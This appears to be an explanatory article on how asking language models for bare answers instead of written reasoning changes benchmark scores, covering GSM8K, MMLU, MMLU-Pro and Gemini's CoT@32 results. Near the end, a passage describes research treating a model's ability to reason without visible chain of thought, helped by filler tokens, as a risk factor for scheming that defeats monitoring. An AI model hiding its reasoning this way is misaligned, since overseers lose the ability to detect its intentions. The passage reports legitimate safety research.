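A program that accepts more answer formats can recover many of these answers. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of small models for phones and laptops, says that small models often fail tests because they don't give answers in the expected format. The company therefore wrote its own evaluation software, which allows for how LFM2 and four competing families, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, tend to format their answers.

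This gives a better estimate of each model's knowledge, but makes scores from different sources harder to compare. Liquid AI warns that its results may differ from those reported elsewhere. It reports 55.23% on MMLU for its model with 1.2 billion parameters and 46.60% for a Llama model of the same size. The approach also depends on the developer having studied how each competing model behaves as carefully as it studied its own, which readers can't easily check.

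The old prompts were still used to test the newest chat products in 2026. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on their public websites with their accuracy through the programming interfaces (APIs) that testers normally use. They took six tests from Hugging Face's first leaderboard, cut them from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative, and kept the 25 examples in the ARC prompts and the 10 in the HellaSwag prompts. Across these and three newer tests, accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the APIs.

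They used such old tests because leading models score close to the maximum on them, so any drop on the website is easy to notice. The format caused them little trouble. Their program searched each reply for an answer in a recognisable form and, if that failed, passed the reply to a second language model to find the answer. This process recovered an answer from 99.9% of replies. People who checked 1,280 of the doubtful or incorrect cases agreed with the program on 98.7% of them.

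## How much ability does a bare answer leave unmeasured?

A bare answer can miss most of a large model's ability on problems that take several steps of calculation, but it usually misses very little on questions of fact. Researchers have measured the difference by giving a model the same questions twice, once asking for the answer alone and once letting it write a chain of thought first.

### Word problems and model size

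Wei and colleagues ran this comparison in 2022 on GSM8K, using the same eight solved problems with and without written working. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
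| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

LaMDA was another Google model. The two models from the GPT-3 series were later versions tuned to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues assumed their sizes.

PaLM's direct score rose by 13 points between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, while its score with reasoning rose by almost 53. Anyone who saw only the direct scores would have thought that size did little for word problems. Reasoning lowered the scores of the smallest models, because they wrote fluent but illogical solutions.

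The number of steps also mattered. On problems that need a single operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without written reasoning. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, it scored 42.2% when answering directly and 94.7% with reasoning. The model could do the individual operations but often failed to combine them without writing out the steps.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the written text was helping. They gave LaMDA 137B three altered prompts on GSM8K:

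| What the model wrote | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| Reasoning in words, then the answer | 14.3 |

The dots gave the model extra computation without any content, and they didn't help. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, though it should have if the written examples merely reminded the model of useful knowledge. Going straight from the problem to an equation was too hard for the model on these problems. In one, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the second half, which lasts 20 minutes. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It treated the minutes as points and also made an arithmetic error, since the expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. When it reasoned in words, it found 5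 points for the second half and 9 in total.

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found that the reasoning was sound in 48. They also read 50 wrong solutions, and 46% of these were almost right, with only a minor error such as a calculator mistake or one missing step. The higher score therefore mostly reflects problems that the model really solved, rather than right numbers reached through nonsense, but the near misses still count as wrong.

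### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a model can often reason through a problem without worked solutions to imitate if the prompt tells it to think step by step. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. They then ran the model again with that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added to the end of the prompt. The model was text-davinci-002, the larger of the two GPT-3 models in the first table.

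| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, direct answers | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith, eight solved examples with bare answers added 16 points to the zero-shot score, while the single sentence "Let's think step by step" added 61. Two bare-answer examples did about as well as eight (33.7% against 33.8%), so the model had apparently learned all it could from them and still lacked room to work through the problem before answering.

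Some of the study's gains from reasoning depend on how the direct prompt is worded. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, the model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with reasoning. Guessing would earn about 50%, so the low direct score suggests that most of the direct replies contained no usable "yes" or "no". When Kojima and colleagues ended the direct prompt with just "The answer is", the direct score rose to 54.3%, while the version with reasoning scored 52.3%, which turned a 42-point gain into a 2-point loss. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the same change raised the direct score from 12.8% to 53.8%, but the score with reasoning was still far higher, at 87.8%.

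Reasoning also lowered some scores. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the model fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Tasks on which models had trailed people

Direct answers had also affected comparisons between models and people. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) studied 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large shared collection of tests. The tasks include sorting words, following directions and working out when an event could have happened. Earlier models, given few-shot prompts with bare answers, had scored below the average human rater on all of them. When the researchers added reasoning to the examples, PaLM 540B passed the average rater on 10 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did so on 17.

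The collection became a standard test under the name BIG-Bench Hard. Smaller models often did worse on it with reasoning than with direct answers. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports both scores for Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. On nine of the tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 37.7% with direct answers and 29.8% with reasoning. The 62-billion-parameter model averages 52.2% and 45.0%, and does better with reasoning on only one of the nine. Yet the untuned PaLM of that size had tripled its score on GSM8K by reasoning, so there is no single size at which written reasoning starts to help.

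### Why MMLU scores changed so little

Written reasoning made little difference on MMLU. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), which compares Google's Gemini Pro with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, reports that chain-of-thought prompts lowered scores somewhat, and suggests this is because most of the questions test knowledge.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, provide a better test of that explanation, because they ran the same models on MMLU and on a harder set that they had built partly from it. The scores are percentages:

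| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0 | 79.4 | 47.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and by 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. It lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by almost 4 points on MMLU but raised them by 4 to 7 on MMLU-Pro. Since the models were the same, the difference between the tests must come from their questions.

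The way Wang and colleagues chose the questions made this likely. They gave MMLU to eight fairly small models and removed every question that more than four of them answered correctly, which was 42% of the set. The filter removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics. They then added problems from science websites and university exams, many of which need long calculations, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The result shows that written reasoning raises scores on MMLU-Pro. MMLU may also contain questions where it helps, but too few to move the average much.

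The standard MMLU-Pro prompt also has five examples, but unlike MMLU's they contain reasoning.

### Gemini Ultra's two scores

In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU. The company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores of 83.7% with the usual five examples and 90.04% with a method labelled "CoT@32". Only the second is above the experts' estimated 89.8%.

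In the second method, the model writes 32 separate chains of thought for each question. If the share that agree on the most common answer reaches a set threshold, a program submits that answer. Otherwise, it discards all 32 and submits the greedy answer the model gives without reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, the program would submit C if 24 of the 32 chains (75%) ended in C, but would use the greedy answer if the most common answer had only 14 votes (44%). Google set the actual threshold using MMLU's validation questions.

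The 6-point gain therefore reflects the combined effect of written reasoning, repeated attempts and a selection rule tuned on labelled questions. Falling back to the direct answer when the chains disagreed would make little sense unless direct answers were often the better choice in those cases.

| Model | Five examples | CoT@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 |

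GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first column and trails by about the same amount in the second. OpenAI had published the first GPT-4 score, but Google measured the second through OpenAI's API, so the small rise between them is a poor estimate of how much GPT-4 gained from reasoning.

### Mathematics and symbols

The uneven results from single benchmarks fit a pattern that Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found across the field in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They collected 1,218 comparisons of direct answers with chains of thought from 110 papers at three conferences. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories combined, the average score was 56.1 without it and 56.8 with it.

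Published results may favour tasks where a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. There was little or no difference on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

They then divided MMLU's questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the total gain from reasoning. An equals sign is a crude marker of mathematics, since a physics problem that the model solves entirely in words would be put in the wrong group, but a few such cases are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

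Another experiment by Sprague and colleagues bears on which kind of ability a bare answer leaves unmeasured. It separated planning (turning a problem into formal steps) from execution (carrying out those steps). Models wrote the plan as a short computer program, then either stated the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or handed the program to a computer to run. Answering at once from the plan recovered only part of the gain on many of the datasets. Working through the steps in writing did much better, and running the program usually did best.

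This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could recite the order of operations but not apply it. In the later models that Sprague and colleagues tested, much of the failure on longer problems came from having to carry out steps without writing them down.

A chain of thought uses far more computation than a single-letter answer, so Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give the direct method the same amount, for example by combining answers from several prompts. By that standard, they don't count chain of thought's 0.7-point gain outside mathematics and logic as a success.

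### Did evaluators overlook reasoning?

The benefit of written solutions was probably not obvious to the people who set the direct-answer convention in 2020. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried written solutions on the MATH dataset in 2021, their GPT-2 model did worse with them.

The model had a reasonable chance to learn to use written solutions, because half of its training sequences on these problems ended in a complete solution and half in a bare answer. Training on solutions also raised its direct-answer score from 6.3% to 6.9%. But the model made poor use of solutions at test time, so it had little to gain from writing its own faulty ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a slightly smaller GPT-2 a correct human solution with only the final answer removed, it got just 40% of the answers right, although many of those answers follow almost immediately from the last line.

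Wei and colleagues' figures suggest that other groups would have seen the same thing. All seven models they tested with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse on GSM8K with reasoning than without it. Few organisations had much larger models in 2020. OpenAI did, but it is unclear how much the original GPT-3 would have gained, because the 175-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues tested had received further training. LaMDA 137B, which is closer in size to GPT-3 than PaLM 540B is, gained only 8 points.

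Direct-answer scores misled people about future progress. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the slow rise of their MATH scores with model size that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They called this impractical and concluded that the problem needed new algorithms. In December 2023, Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% with four examples. The usual four examples for MATH contain worked solutions, but written reasoning can't explain the whole gain because better training must also have contributed.

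Hendrycks and colleagues had written that once models stopped confusing themselves with their own text, they could learn to use solutions as working space and become more accurate. The evidence available in 2021 justified asking small models for bare answers. But from 2022 onwards, a group that tested a large model on mathematics this way was choosing to leave out a skill that others had already measured.

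### When a direct answer isn't direct

All these comparisons assume that the model answers directly when asked to. This is safe to assume for a base model under letter scoring, but not for a modern chat model. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the direct condition.

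They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters in three ways. For chain of thought, they asked the model for reasoning. For a "requested" direct answer, they asked for the final answer without any working. For a "forced" direct answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. They repeated everything with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that the result didn't depend on a single wording.

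The models often wrote more than the bare answer requested. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, a selection of problems from the MATH dataset, 43% of the answers ran past 16 tokens. A language model judged that roughly two-thirds of these long answers contained real reasoning steps, and it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

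The effect is clearest in Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model, which is commercial and was run with its reasoning mode off. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 problems with numerical answers. Chain of thought added 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced answers.

A simple calculation connects the two. If long "direct" answers score about as well as a chain of thought and short ones about as well as forced answers, then only the short ones leave anything to gain. With *w* as the share of long answers:

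gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, not far from the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The formula also worked fairly well for most other models on MATH-500. It failed on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, where an answer may be long just because it is a long name.

In about one in five pairs of models, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from reasoning. The switch also weakened the old conclusion that larger models gain more from reasoning than smaller ones from the same family. On MATH-500, this was true in seven of eight single-developer families with requested answers, but in only four with forced answers.

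The traditional five-shot prompt can also leave ability unmeasured. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before each GSM8K problem, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and average accuracy was 5.67 points lower than with a plain request for the answer. With forced answers in both conditions, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples helped the models a little with the task itself but stopped them from reasoning. A chat model can therefore score lower with five-shot prompts than with zero-shot prompts, even if the examples don't make it worse at the task.

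### Measuring unwritten ability on purpose

Asking for bare answers makes sense when a tester wants to know which facts a model has learned. On such questions, written reasoning changes the score little, takes much longer to generate and adds new ways to fail, such as a reply that never reaches its answer. Reporting MMLU's mathematical questions separately would make the direct score on the rest a purer measure of recall.

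A newer reason comes from AI safety. Developers and outside researchers read models' written reasoning partly to catch bad intentions, and this works less well if a model can do the important thinking without writing it down. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, treats this ability as a risk factor for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims. He had models answer easy mathematics problems immediately and reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve the problems that a model gets right half the time. The human times are the weak part of the design, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated them for a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

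Researchers can test how well models trained to reason at length perform without that reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports such a test on four open-weight models, which normally write a long chain of thought in a separate block before they answer. The researchers replaced the block's contents with filler text and made the models answer immediately.

| Test | Accuracy lost without the chain |
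|---|---|
| MATH-500, four models | 52 to 60 points |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B | 82 points |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | 69 points |

Qwen3-32B lost 82 points without its chain of thought, so it could solve at most about 18% of the 2024 competition that way. On MATH-500, larger models solved more problems without a chain of thought, but they also solved harder problems with one, so the share of problems that depended on it stayed about the same.

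These models were trained to use a chain, so replacing it with filler gives them an unfamiliar input, and part of the loss may come from that disruption. The study erased the chain in four different ways, and the results differed by at most 11 points.

However, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a companion study to Greenblatt's, found that recent models do better at mathematics without written reasoning if the prompt contains meaningless extra tokens or repeats the problem. This was already true of Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, though Wei and colleagues' row of dots did not help LaMDA and PaLM in 2022.

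A model passes every token through the same fixed series of layers, so extra tokens let it do more computation in parallel. Written reasoning also puts intermediate results back into the text, where later steps can build on them. But if padding alone can raise a score, testers also have to hold the prompt length constant and report it.

Direct answers are also getting harder to obtain. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. A tester can still ask such a model for a bare answer or write the start of the answer for it, but Ariel and colleagues' results show that these two methods can give very different scores.
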